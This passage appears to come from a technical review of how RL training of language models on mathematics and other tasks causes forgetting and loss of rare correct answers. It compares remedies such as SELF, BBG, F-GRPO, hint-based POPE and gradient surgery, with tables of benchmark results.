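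After three stages, the 8-billion-parameter model solved the first problem in only 11 of 16 attempts, down from 16 of 16 in the first stage. The researchers then trained it on that problem again and tracked four versions of another question, which the model now always solved.

| Step of retraining | First problem, correct out of 16 | Four versions of the other question, correct out of 64 | Development score |
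|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11 | 64 | 78.12 |
| 25 | 10 | 22 | 73.96 |
| 75 | 11 | 25 | 76.04 |
| 125 | 16 | 24 | 71.88 |
| 200 | 16 | 23 | 75.00 |

A fall from 64 to 23 is far too large to be sampling noise. The training set contained only the first problem, so updates made for that problem must have caused the fall, which makes this negative interference in the strict sense.

Almost all of the loss on the other question had happened by step 25, when the model was no better at the first problem than before. When the model did improve at the first problem, around step 125, its performance on the other question hardly changed. This timing does not fit well with the study's description of the loss as a result of relearning the first problem. The first few updates did the damage, and this may have had little to do with solving the first problem. Restarting training does not seem to be enough to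 cause such a loss. When training moved from the second problem to the third, which were both versions of the other question, the model kept solving the second in all 16 attempts at every check.

The lower development score is weaker evidence because the researchers had picked the starting checkpoint for its top score on those 192 problems, so some decline was likely whatever they did next. The drop of 3.12 points is also only six problems. On the full benchmarks, MATH-500 fell from 86.8% to 84.8%, and We-Math, a test with diagrams, fell from 73.5% to 72.1%.

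Only one retraining run, of one model on one problem, supports the headline result. The four versions belong to one family of questions, so they are not four independent losses. The results from the nine earlier stages, three for each model, are mixed.

- The 2-billion-parameter model kept its first problem at 16 of 16 at every check in the next two stages.
- The 8-billion-parameter model dropped from 16 of 16 on its first problem to an average of 10 while it trained on the second. It averaged 11.6 while it trained on the third.
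- The 4-billion-parameter model got worse at its first problem while training on it, from 5 of 16 to zero. In the same stage, its success on the problem chosen next fell from 11 of 16 to zero, and its success on the one chosen after that rose from 3 to 16.

In the third case, updates for one problem ruined the model's performance on a second and taught it to solve a third. The study does not explain why the model got worse at the problem it was training on. As in the single-problem runs described earlier, training for hundreds of steps on one problem exaggerates that problem's influence compared with training on an ordinary batch.

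### From chat to mathematics and back

Cai, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery*, trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics and general chat one after the other, in both orders, with two passes through each dataset. A checker scored the mathematics answers, but a second model scored the chat answers, so half of the training was not RLVR. The table gives average benchmark scores.

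| Training | Mathematics | Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics only | 61.3 | 3.3 |
| Chat only | 54.8 | 47.9 |
| Mathematics, then chat | 60.0 | 38.3 |
| Chat, then mathematics | 60.4 | 41.0 |

Training the chat model on mathematics lowered its chat score by 6.9 points, while training the mathematics model on chat lowered its mathematics score by only 1.3. The size of the drop depends on how long each stage lasts. After four passes through the chat data, two passes through the mathematics data lowered the chat score by 3.5 points, and four lowered it by 10.4.

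The order also affected how much the model learned in the second stage. Its chat score ended 9.6 points lower when it trained on mathematics first than when it trained on chat alone. Cai and colleagues call this rigidity and link it to entropy, a measure of how varied the model's word choices are. Mathematics training lowered entropy, while chat training raised it. A model that enters the chat stage with less varied answers has fewer alternatives to learn from. This resembles the effect of sharpening on rare correct answers, except that it harms performance on the new task rather than the old one.

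When Cai and colleagues added a third stage, on following instructions, the results depended even more on the order. A model trained on chat, then mathematics, then instructions scored 59.9 in mathematics, while one trained on mathematics, then chat, then instructions scored 0.9. The near-zero score suggests that the model stopped giving answers in a format the checker could read, not that it forgot how to calculate. Earlier trials in the same study support this explanation, since mathematics scores collapsed during chat training unless the first stage had also rewarded a strict answer format.

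Another model in the study trained on all three kinds of data at once. It scored 59.3 in mathematics and 49.3 in chat, while the better of the two sequences scored 59.9 and 31.5. Keeping chat data in the batches therefore prevented most of the loss in chat performance. This matches the bandit's prediction for a task that can still produce its own updates. Some interference remained, since models trained on a mixture of only mathematics and chat still scored below models trained on a single subject.

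*To Mix or To Merge* (2026) found much less interference between subjects. The researchers gave Qwen3-4B-Base supervised training on 14 million examples, then trained five copies with RL, one each on mathematics, programming, science, instruction following and the use of software tools. Of the 36 benchmark scores in subjects that a copy had not trained on, 33 rose and the other three fell by less than a point. The broad supervised stage may explain part of the contrast with Cai and colleagues, who started from a model without one. All five subjects also had rewards that a program could check.

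The researchers trained a sixth model on all five subjects at once and compared it with the mathematics-only model on the 30 problems of AIME 2025, using 64 answers per problem. According to their text, training on all subjects helped on 16 problems, hurt on 11 and made no difference on 3, but their table of results shows 12, 9 and 9. The text also counts as a loss a problem on which the score rose from 11% to 13%. The table is probably right, since its averages match the benchmark scores reported elsewhere in the paper.

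Many of the differences are small enough to be noise. By a rough calculation, four gains and three losses exceed two standard errors. The largest gain was from 5% to 55%, and the largest loss was from 81% to 58%. All three clear losses were on problems that the mathematics-only model solved more than 80% of the time. Success rates on the problems it solved less than 12% of the time stayed about the same, apart from the one that rose to 55%. These results therefore show no sign that training on other subjects hurts performance on hard mathematics problems.

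This comparison involves training on a mixture rather than in sequence, and the mixed model trained for 1,000 steps while the mathematics model trained for 400. Judging by the dataset sizes, the mixed model trained on about 32,000 mathematics prompts and the mathematics model on 51,200. If the mixed model did worse on a problem, the cause may have been interference or less mathematics training.

A model can also lose an ability without its benchmark scores showing it. The researchers asked each model to judge whether its own reasoning supported a correct answer. The average score fell from 83.3 after supervised training to 58.1 after RL on all five subjects, even though benchmark scores had risen. Each model judged its own answers, so the tests were not identical, but a drop of 25 points is large.

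### Reinforcement learning compared with supervised training

Several studies have found that RL causes much less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning. Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, trained Llama and Qwen models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on one of three tasks: following instructions, answering general-knowledge questions, or combining given numbers to reach a target. They measured the average change in accuracy on the other tasks, on MATH and on two safety tests. The supervised runs trained on correct answers from a larger Llama model. Each cell in the table gives the gain on the trained task followed by the loss on the others, in percentage points. A negative loss is an improvement.

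| Model | Training | Instructions | Knowledge | Number puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Supervised | 25.2 / 27.8 | 11.1 / 38.5 | 25.5 / 36.4 |
| | GRPO | 18.4 / 3.4 | 14.6 / −0.2 | 60.4 / −0.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Supervised | 24.2 / 5.6 | 9.4 / 14.6 | 10.4 / 29.2 |
| | GRPO | 17.0 / 0.2 | 8.4 / 0.2 | 29.2 / −0.3 |

On the number puzzles, GRPO gained more than twice as much as supervised training and lost nothing on other tasks, so it did not forget less just because it learned less. Lowering the learning rate reduced forgetting in supervised training, but the model then scored lower on the new task.

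In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) made the comparison between RL and supervised training fairer. They trained dozens of versions of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with different settings and compared the best trade-offs each method could reach between learning the new task and forgetting. They trained on mathematics, chemistry questions or tool use, and tested for forgetting on six unrelated benchmarks. RL left the scores on those benchmarks almost unchanged as the model improved on the new task. Supervised training lowered them, most steeply when the new task was mathematics.

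Both groups attribute the difference to on-policy sampling, which means training on answers generated by the current model. Shenfeld and colleagues compared on-policy and off-policy training, each with and without penalties for wrong answers. The two on-policy methods caused little forgetting, with or without penalties, and the two off-policy methods caused more. Chen, Razin and colleagues found that removing GRPO's penalty for drift made little difference to forgetting in most cases. Supervised training on correct answers from the initial model caused severe forgetting, but generating new answers with the current model at the start of each pass through the data prevented most of it.

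### Drift from the base model as a predictor

Shenfeld and colleagues propose a general rule that the further a model moves from its starting version on the new task, the more it forgets on other tasks. They measure this distance as the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the base model to the trained one, using only new-task prompts.

The first test of the rule used a small image network. The network learned to label handwritten digits, and any label was correct if it was even for an even digit or odd for an odd one, so many sets of labels were equally correct. The divergence accounted for 96% of the variance in how much the network forgot about recognising clothing, compared with 34 to 58% for measures of how far the parameters had moved. In language models, the divergence accounted for 71% of the variance in forgetting.

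Two further results from the small network help to explain the rule. First, supervised training on correct labels chosen to keep the divergence as low as possible caused even less forgetting than RL, so on-policy sampling is not the only way to stay close to the base model. Second, Shenfeld and colleagues compared each update with the gradient that would increase the network's error on clothing, which amounts to applying the influence formula to an old task. Updates that caused more divergence on the new task pointed more in the direction of that gradient.

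Other results fit the rule less well. Chen, Razin and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.52 between divergence and forgetting. When they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on general knowledge, using the larger model's answers produced more divergence than using the initial model's answers (9.2 against 3.0) but a smaller loss (11.9 points against 14.0). *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) conflicts with the rule more sharply, because its RL model diverged further from the base model than the supervised model did, yet kept more of its earlier ability and more of the internal components behind that ability.

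The advantage of RL has limits. In a simulation by Chen, Razin and colleagues, the analogue of RL also began to forget when the new task was far from anything the model already did. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) points out that the results of supervised training depend on the source of the answers the model copies. Demonstrations from a large Qwen model caused much broader forgetting in a Gemma model than in a smaller Qwen model. The supervised Qwen model beat the RL models on GPQA-Diamond, which was outside its training subject.

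*A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) models old and new behaviour as two separate peaks in a distribution. Supervised training on new data alone drives the weight of the old peak to zero, while an RL-style objective can preserve it. But the RL target in that analysis explicitly includes the old behaviour. The result may therefore not apply to many of the RLVR runs described earlier, which had no drift penalty or other term in their objective for keeping the model's old answers.

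### How RL can forget little and still lose rare answers

These findings are compatible with the lost coverage described in earlier sections, because a model trained with RL can have good average accuracy and still stop solving some problems that it used to solve occasionally. The comparisons with supervised training measured average accuracy, mostly on tasks from other subjects, whereas the studies of interference counted the occasionally solved problems, usually within mathematics.

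Suppose the base model solves a problem 2% of the time, and training reduces this to 0.02% without changing the relative shares of the other answers. The divergence on that problem, in the direction that Shenfeld and colleagues use, is only about 0.07, while the smallest that Chen, Razin and colleagues report for any GRPO run is 0.4. Yet pass@256 on the problem falls from 99.4% to 5%. If this happened to one problem in twenty on a benchmark and nothing else changed, coverage would fall by 4.7 points, but average accuracy would fall by only 0.1 points, which researchers studying forgetting would record as no loss.

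Shenfeld and colleagues also prove that policy-gradient training reaches the solution closest to the starting model. Their theorem does not rule out sharpening at the expense of rare correct answers, because it assumes that after each round of sampling, the model fits the correct answers fully or almost fully before it samples again. RLVR takes smaller steps. In the earlier example, the model gives one correct answer 70% of the time, another 10% and a wrong answer 20%. A full fit would raise the correct answers to 87.5% and 12.5% and eliminate the wrong one, but a single ordinary gradient step lowered the rarer correct answer to 9.5%.

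*SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists* also measured average accuracy across subjects, so its finding of little interference is compatible with lost coverage too.

On-policy sampling probably contributes to both results. A model that learns from its own answers keeps training on what it already does often, which limits the damage to its common abilities. But it gets little training on answers it rarely produces, so it can lose them. Supervised training can preserve a rare solution that is in its data, but it can also overwrite behaviours that the data leave out.

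## What attempted remedies show about the cause

If training on easy problems makes the model worse at hard ones, training less on the easy ones should restore lost coverage. If the model stops improving on hard problems because it almost never solves them, helping it solve a few should let it improve again. Researchers have tried both remedies, as well as removing conflicts between gradients and keeping old solutions in the training data. But a remedy can work without proving the explanation behind it. Anything that makes the model change less will tend to preserve coverage, so the most informative comparisons are with ordinary runs that stopped early or used a lower learning rate.

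### Training only where the most likely answer fails

Nguyen and colleagues designed SELF (Selective Examples with Low-likelihood and Forward-KL) to stop well-solved problems from dominating the updates. For each training problem, the model writes a greedy answer as well as its usual rollouts. If the greedy answer is correct, the rewards for that problem do not affect the update. SELF also adds a penalty for drifting from the base model, with a weight of 0.0001.

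The formula printed in the paper appears to do the opposite of what the text describes, since it keeps the rewards only when the greedy answer is correct. This is probably a misprint, because the average training reward was lower under SELF than under GRPO, which fits the text.

The drift penalty differs from the usual one in RLVR, which is the reverse Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. The two versions average over different answers:

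reverse KL = Σ π(y) · ln(π(y) / π_base(y))

forward KL = Σ π_base(y) · ln(π_base(y) / π(y))

Reverse KL gives almost no weight to an answer that the current model has stopped writing. Forward KL weights each answer by how often the base model wrote it, so a lost answer still counts. Suppose the base model gives the correct answer to a problem 2% of the time, and training makes that answer rarer without changing the other answers' proportions to one another.

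| Correct answer after training | Reverse KL | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02% | 0.019 | 0.073 |
| One in a million | 0.020 | 0.178 |
| Never | 0.020 | infinite |

Minimising forward KL amounts to supervised training on the base model's own answers, including the wrong ones.

The next table shows scores averaged over AIME 2024, AIME 2025, MATH-500 and Minerva. Coverage again means pass@1024 on the AIME tests and pass@256 on the others.

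| Model | Method | Pass@1 (%) | Coverage (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | Base | 22.5 | 77.5 |
| | GRPO | 30.1 | 73.0 |
| | SELF | 29.1 | 78.8 |
| Qwen 7B | Base | 23.8 | 78.1 |
| | GRPO | 38.0 | 74.2 |
| | SELF | 37.7 | 82.8 |
| Llama 3B | Base | 9.7 | 60.6 |
| | GRPO | 20.5 | 53.4 |
| | SELF | 20.8 | 63.0 |

SELF had higher coverage than GRPO in all 12 pairings of model and test, and higher coverage than the base model in nine. Its pass@1 was lower than GRPO's in seven, by at most 2.1 points. Generating the extra greedy answers took about as much time as skipping problems saved.

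Nguyen and colleagues did not test the filter and the penalty separately, so these gains could come from either or both. If the filter alone restored coverage, that would point to updates on well-solved problems as a cause of the loss. The same result from the penalty alone would show only that rehearsing old answers preserves them, not why they were being lost. The small weight on the penalty suggests that the filter produced most of the gains, but confirming this would require a run with each part alone.

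SELF also reduced the changes in log-probability on the probe set and kept the model's word choices more varied. Any method that changed the model less would do both, but that does not easily explain why average coverage rose above the base model's for all three models. Comparing SELF with a GRPO checkpoint from the first 300 steps would be fairer than comparing it with the final one, because the 1.5B model's coverage fell below the base model's only after step 300.

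### Weighting problems by their possible gain in pass@k

Bayesian Boundary Gating (BBG), from Chen and colleagues, gives each problem a weight based on how much it could still add to pass@k. A small rise in a problem's success rate p raises its pass@k by k(1 − p)^(k−1) times as much. Since nobody knows p during training, Chen and colleagues start by treating all values between 0 and 1 as equally likely. They then use the number of correct rollouts to work out which values are now more plausible, and average the gain over them. For eight rollouts, the weight is

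9k / (k + 8) with no correct rollouts

72k / ((k + 7)(k + 8)) with one

| Correct rollouts out of 8 | Weight for k = 256 | Weight for k = 16 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.73 | 6.00 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 2.09 |
| 2 | 0.007 | 0.66 |
| 3 | 0.0002 | 0.19 |
| 4 or more | close to 0 | below 0.05, set to 0 |

At k = 256, groups with no correct rollouts would receive 97% of the total weight. The experiments used k = 16, which gives more weight to problems the model sometimes solves.

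Chen and colleagues added these weights to other researchers' variant of REINFORCE, which gives correct answers less weight. The table compares BBG with the simpler remedies described earlier, stopping early and skipping groups with many successes. The percentages are averages over MATH-500, OlympiadBench and Minerva. AIME 2025 has a separate column because it contains only 30 problems.

| Training | Pass@1 (%) | Pass@256 (%) | AIME problems solved in 256 attempts |
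|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 39.1 | 85.2 | 16 |
| All problems, 20 epochs | 51.3 | 82.0 | 16 |
| Stopped after 10 epochs | 50.2 | 83.1 | 17 |
| Stopped after 5 epochs | 48.8 | 84.5 | 16 |
| No updates on 8 of 8 | 48.4 | 84.1 | 18 |
| No updates on 7 or 8 of 8 | 49.0 | 84.2 | 18 |
| No updates on 6 to 8 of 8 | 48.8 | 84.7 | 16 |
| BBG | 49.9 | 85.4 | 19 |

On AIME 2025, BBG raised pass@256 from the base model's 53.3% to 63.3%, a gain of three problems. Skipping only the fully solved groups led to a gain of two problems. More varied guessing could account for some of this, since 256 random guesses would include the right answer to an AIME problem about 23% of the time.

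The comparison with stopping after ten epochs is more informative. BBG had almost the same pass@1 on the other three tests and solved 2.3 percentage points more of the problems within 256 attempts. This suggests that coverage depends on both which problems the model trains on and how much it trains. BBG's margin over the best of the simpler methods is a smaller 0.7 points, and Chen and colleagues ran each method only once. BBG's reported scores on OlympiadBench and Minerva are identical at k = 1, 4 and 8, although the base model's scores on the two tests differ. That may be a coincidence or a copying error.

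BBG also changes the balance between rewards and penalties, because the groups with the largest weight contain only wrong answers. If the four kinds of group that BBG keeps were equally common, penalties would make up about 98% of the total weight before any baseline is applied, compared with about 77% for the underlying method if all nine kinds were equally common. The extra coverage might therefore come partly from more varied answers, as it might in the runs restricted to problems without successes. Running BBG with the original balance would test this.

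Heavy penalties are also risky. When Nguyen and colleagues tried the same variant of REINFORCE without BBG's weights, average accuracy began to fall before step 300. They attribute this to REINFORCE's high variance and suspect that repeated penalties can also make meaningless tokens more likely.

### Shrinking updates on well-solved problems

In *F-GRPO*, Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026) reduce the updates on well-solved problems instead of removing them. They multiply every advantage in a group of N rollouts by

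(1 − number correct / N)^γ

γ was 0.5 in most runs. At that value, a group of eight rollouts keeps 35% of its usual update if seven are correct, 71% if four are correct, and 94% if one is correct.

The idea comes from an analysis of rare solutions within a single problem. Suppose a model solves a problem half the time, and one unusual correct solution makes up 2% of its answers. The probability that a group of rollouts produces an update but doesn't include that solution is 48% with two rollouts, 84% with eight and 52% with 32. Pairs often produce no update because both rollouts get the same reward, while groups of 32 often include the unusual solution. Groups of eight usually produce an update without including it, which can only make it rarer relative to the common solutions.

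However, a loss of variety does not by itself lower pass@k. Plyusov and colleagues therefore also trained a model on mazes and accepted only one sequence of moves for each maze, so there were no alternative solutions to lose. With group sizes from 4 to 128, GRPO's final pass@256 was between 67.3% and 76.9%, while F-GRPO's with γ = 0.5 was between 75.9% and 96.5%. GRPO's pass@1 was almost as high as its pass@256, so the model solved most mazes either nearly every time or almost never. Losses on mazes with one accepted path must come from interference between mazes or from sharpening toward wrong paths.

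On language models, F-GRPO and its counterparts for two related algorithms raised average maths pass@256 in all nine combinations of model and algorithm, by a mean of 3.9 points. As a control, which many other studies lack, Plyusov and colleagues also ran ordinary GRPO with a learning rate low enough to match the average reduction in F-GRPO's updates. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-7B, averaged separately over six maths tests and three tests of science, logic and following instructions.

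| Method | Maths pass@1 (%) | Maths pass@256 (%) | Other tests, pass@256 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.9 | 70.5 | 70.7 |
| GRPO | 37.3 | 64.1 | 55.9 |
| GRPO, lower learning rate | 37.8 | 69.2 | 57.9 |
| GRPO, drift penalty | 37.2 | 72.0 | 60.0 |
| F-GRPO | 38.6 | 70.3 | 63.3 |

In mathematics, the lower learning rate alone produced 5.1 of the 6.2 points that F-GRPO gained over GRPO. Most of that improvement therefore says little about whether solved problems were to blame. On the other tests, the lower learning rate produced only 2.0 of the 7.4 points, so it seems to matter there which problems have their updates reduced. (GRPO with 32 rollouts per problem reached about the same maths coverage as F-GRPO with eight.)

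The drift penalty raised maths coverage more than F-GRPO did. This conflicts with Nguyen and colleagues' argument that the usual drift penalty, reverse KL, would do little to protect rare answers. They are right that reverse KL responds weakly when one rare answer disappears. But it also opposes the larger changes that training makes to common answers, and so may limit the side effects of those changes on rare ones.

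### Starting a hard problem partway through

These methods reduce the influence of easy problems, but they do not give the model correct answers to problems it never solves. Privileged on-policy exploration (POPE), from Qu and colleagues, addresses that problem with hints. It starts from a reference solution to each hard problem, usually written by a person, and proceeds as follows:

1. Cut the solution off at several evenly spaced points and have the base model continue from each one.
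2. Choose the shortest opening from which the base model reaches the right answer at least once. If none works, choose a random opening shorter than a quarter of the solution.
3. Add this opening to the prompt, with an instruction to study it and continue from where it stops.
4. Train with GRPO on equal numbers of prompts with and without hints.

The hint's words are never training targets. The model receives rewards only for what it writes itself, so the method remains on-policy. The scores below are for the hard training problems, tested without hints.

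| Easy problems added to 256 hard ones | Hints in training | Pass@1 (%) | Pass@16 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 13.6 | 32.9 |
| | Yes | 15.5 | 42.5 |
| 256 | No | 8.2 | 23.8 |
| | Yes | 14.3 | 38.9 |
| 1,000 | No | 2.2 | 25.1 |
| | Yes | 14.0 | 36.4 |

Adding 256 easy problems lowered pass@16 by 9.1 points without hints and by 3.6 points with them, so hints removed about 60% of the harm. They also removed the plateau in pass@32 that the mixture without hints had reached. With 1,000 easy problems, hints reduced the loss in pass@1 from 11.3 points to 1.5, but the loss in pass@16 only from 7.8 to 6.1.

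This fits ray interference, but hints also change how often the model practises hard problems. If training draws prompts evenly, adding the hinted versions raises the share of rollouts on hard problems from half to two thirds in the smaller mixture, and from about 20% to 34% in the larger one. Adding a second, unhinted copy of each hard problem instead would show how much of the benefit comes from the extra practice alone.

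Hints may work more by pairing a hard problem with an easy one that teaches the same steps than by shielding the hard problem from interference. Qu and colleagues tested three training companions for one hard problem: a hinted version of it, a related easy problem, and an unrelated easy problem. All three were about equally easy for the base model, but only the hinted version clearly sped up learning compared with training on the hard problem alone.

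The reference solutions also contain information that the other runs did not have, but that information does not help in every form. Supervised training on the full solutions gave a pass@16 of 12.4% on the hard set. Supervised training on the same openings, followed by the model's own successful continuations, gave 24.5%. Both scores are below the 32.9% from ordinary RL on the hard problems.

Qu and colleagues tested how learning carries over to prompts without hints by changing the instruction to forbid the model from repeating or rephrasing any of the hint. Performance on hinted problems improved, but pass@32 without hints fell. They conclude that the model normally restates parts of the hint in its own words, which later helps it reach similar points unaided. Training with hints also helped beyond the training problems, raising pass@16 on HMMT 2025, the harder competition test, from 60.1%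 to 70.4% in the mixture with 1,000 easy problems.

Making the model's output more random did not help as hints did. In one run, Qu and colleagues added a bonus for varied word choices and a drift penalty. In another, they allowed larger updates on rare successes. The output became increasingly random in both runs, but the model did not solve noticeably more of the hard problems.

### Why rewarding pass@k did not help the hardest problems

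Training directly for pass@k would seem to favour hard problems, because it gives them more weight, as the bandit calculation showed. Qu and colleagues tested it on their hard set with a rule that rewards rollouts for their part in a successful set of k. If c of n rollouts are correct, each correct one receives k/n, and each wrong one receives

(k/n) · (1 − C(n−1−c, k−1) / C(n−1, k−1))

The part in brackets is the probability that k − 1 of the other rollouts, chosen at random, include a correct one. Since the paper's version of GRPO does not divide by the standard deviation, the size of an update depends on the gap between the rewards for right and wrong rollouts. The table shows that gap for groups of eight rollouts, as a multiple of the gap under ordinary rewards. The paper does not include this calculation.

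| Correct rollouts out of 8 | k = 2 | k = 4 | k = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.71 | 2.29 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.43 | 1.14 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.86 | 0.11 | 0 |

With k = 4, a group with one correct rollout gets more than twice its usual update, while a group with four gets about a ninth of its usual update. This shifts training toward hard problems, as intended. But if no rollout is correct, every reward is zero for every k. At the start of training, about 96% of groups from Qu and colleagues' hard set would have had no correct rollouts, so scaling their updates would have had no effect.

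In the experiments, raising k lowered both the average success rate and the number of hard problems solved. Qu and colleagues offer a second reason: wrong rollouts share in the reward, which shrinks the gap between right and wrong ones. Whether the gap shrinks depends on k. In a group of eight rollouts with one success, the gap is wider at k = 4 than under ordinary rewards, but it disappears at k = 8. Training for pass@8 with only eight rollouts therefore produces no update from any group, since a single success gives every rollout the same reward.

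Barakat and colleagues had better results when they trained for pass@8, but their model already solved 70% of its test problems on a single attempt. Pass@k rewards can redirect training toward problems that the model sometimes solves, but they cannot start progress on problems it never solves. This is why hints succeeded on a problem set where these rewards failed.

### Removing conflicting parts of gradients

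Gradient surgery targets interference most directly. If the gradients of two tasks have a negative inner product, the procedure removes from each gradient the part that opposes the other:

new g_A = g_A − (g_A · g_B / |g_B|²) · g_B

and likewise for g_B. It then adds the two results. If the inner product is zero or positive, both gradients stay as they are.

For example, suppose an easy problem has the gradient (2, 0) and a hard one has (−0.5, 0.5). Their inner product is −1. The projection changes the easy problem's gradient to (1, 1) and the hard problem's to (0, 0.5).

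| Update | Direction | Effect on easy problem | Effect on hard problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | (1.5, 0.5) | +3 | −0.5 |
| After surgery | (1, 1.5) | +2 | +0.25 |

The effects are inner products with the original gradients, so they give the rate of change for a small step. Surgery turns the hard problem's decline into a gain and slows improvement on the easy problem. In the two-context bandit, with success rates of 5% and 50%, it would change the hard problem's rate from −0.0074 to +0.0034. The gain is still slow because surgery does not make up for the shortage of successful answers. Under GRPO, a problem with no correct rollouts has a gradient of zero, so surgery cannot protect it. Applied to individual problems, surgery would therefore help those that the model sometimes solves but not the hardest ones.

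Cai and colleagues applied gradient surgery to whole subjects instead of single problems. They mixed mathematics with general chat and compared the gradients from the two. Their modular version compares the gradients separately in each component of the network, such as the attention block in one layer, so a conflict in one component does not change the update in the others.

| Model | Method | Mathematics | Chat | Average over all tests |
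|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Plain mixing | 58.9 | 38.0 | 40.4 |
| | Global surgery | 58.7 | 49.4 | 44.2 |
| | Modular surgery | 60.0 | 50.6 | 44.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Plain mixing | 34.1 | 23.4 | 25.9 |
| | Global surgery | 37.3 | 28.5 | 30.1 |
| | Modular surgery | 33.5 | 32.8 | 30.2 |

Chat accounted for about three quarters of Qwen's total gain from modular surgery over plain mixing, and about three fifths of Llama's. About seven eighths of Qwen's chat gain came from one of the three chat tests, AlpacaEval 2, where its score rose from 26.2 to 59.3. Qwen also improved at following instructions, from 22.1 to 28.2, and Llama improved on tests of general knowledge and logic, from 23.7 to 29.3, although neither model had trained on those tasks. In mathematics, the only part of the training that used RLVR, Qwen gained 1.1 points from modular surgery and Llama lost 0.6.

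The results support the view that gradient conflicts between mathematics and chat do some harm. They provide little evidence about easy and hard mathematics problems, and Cai and colleagues did not measure coverage. A stronger test would also tune plain mixing, because Cai and colleagues took most of their training settings from earlier work and gradient surgery changes the size of each update as well as its direction. The learning-rate control for F-GRPO shows how much of a method's apparent advantage a better-tuned baseline can remove. The mixture's proportions alone do not seem to explain the conflict, since a mixture with 90% mathematics still scored below training on mathematics alone.

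Cai and colleagues also tested the procedure with certain components left out. Performance in both subjects dropped sharply when they left out the layer-normalisation parameters, which rescale signals inside the network, even though these are the smallest group of parameters. If the same holds for individual problems, a cosine over the whole model could be close to zero even when there is a damaging conflict in a small set of parameters.

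### Training on old solutions again

Another approach repairs the damage from interference without preventing the interference itself. The replay experiments by Shen and colleagues and by Qin and colleagues, described earlier, did this with some success. The forward KL penalty in SELF works similarly, but it makes the model rehearse everything the base model used to write.

The success of replay shows that models lose abilities they could have kept, but not why they lose them. Training on an old solution again would restore it whether training on other problems had displaced it or the model had come to favour a different answer to the same problem. A more informative test would be to replay old solutions to only half of the solved problems. If the model also retained the other half better than it does without replay, the benefit would have to come from shared parameters. If only the replayed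 half improved, replay would be correcting each loss separately.

Replay also protects hard problems less well than easy ones, because it needs a correct answer to store. Over 20 epochs with eight rollouts each, a problem with a steady success rate of 0.5% has about a 55% chance of yielding at least one correct answer. Held-out problems never supply answers to store, so replay can help them only through what they share with the training set.

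### The cost in single-attempt accuracy

Methods that protect coverage are often somewhat less accurate than GRPO. BBG's pass@1 was 37.1% on OlympiadBench, compared with 39.6% for GRPO, and 75.6% on MATH-500, compared with 77.5%. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their method may be a poor choice when a user will see only one answer. F-GRPO, however, matched or exceeded the maths pass@1 of the algorithm it modified in all nine comparisons.

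A shortfall of this kind can occur without any conflict between problems. If a method stops training on a problem once the model solves it 80% of the time, and GRPO would have raised that to 95%, the method's accuracy on that problem ends up 15 points lower than GRPO's, but its coverage is almost the same. SELF and BBG both finished well above the base model in pass@1, which fits this explanation.

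Less practice on easy problems does not easily explain a fall below the starting accuracy, like the one Barakat and colleagues recorded when they trained for pass@8. It could slow improvement on those problems but could not lower accuracy on them, so at least part of that drop probably reflects a real conflict between problems.
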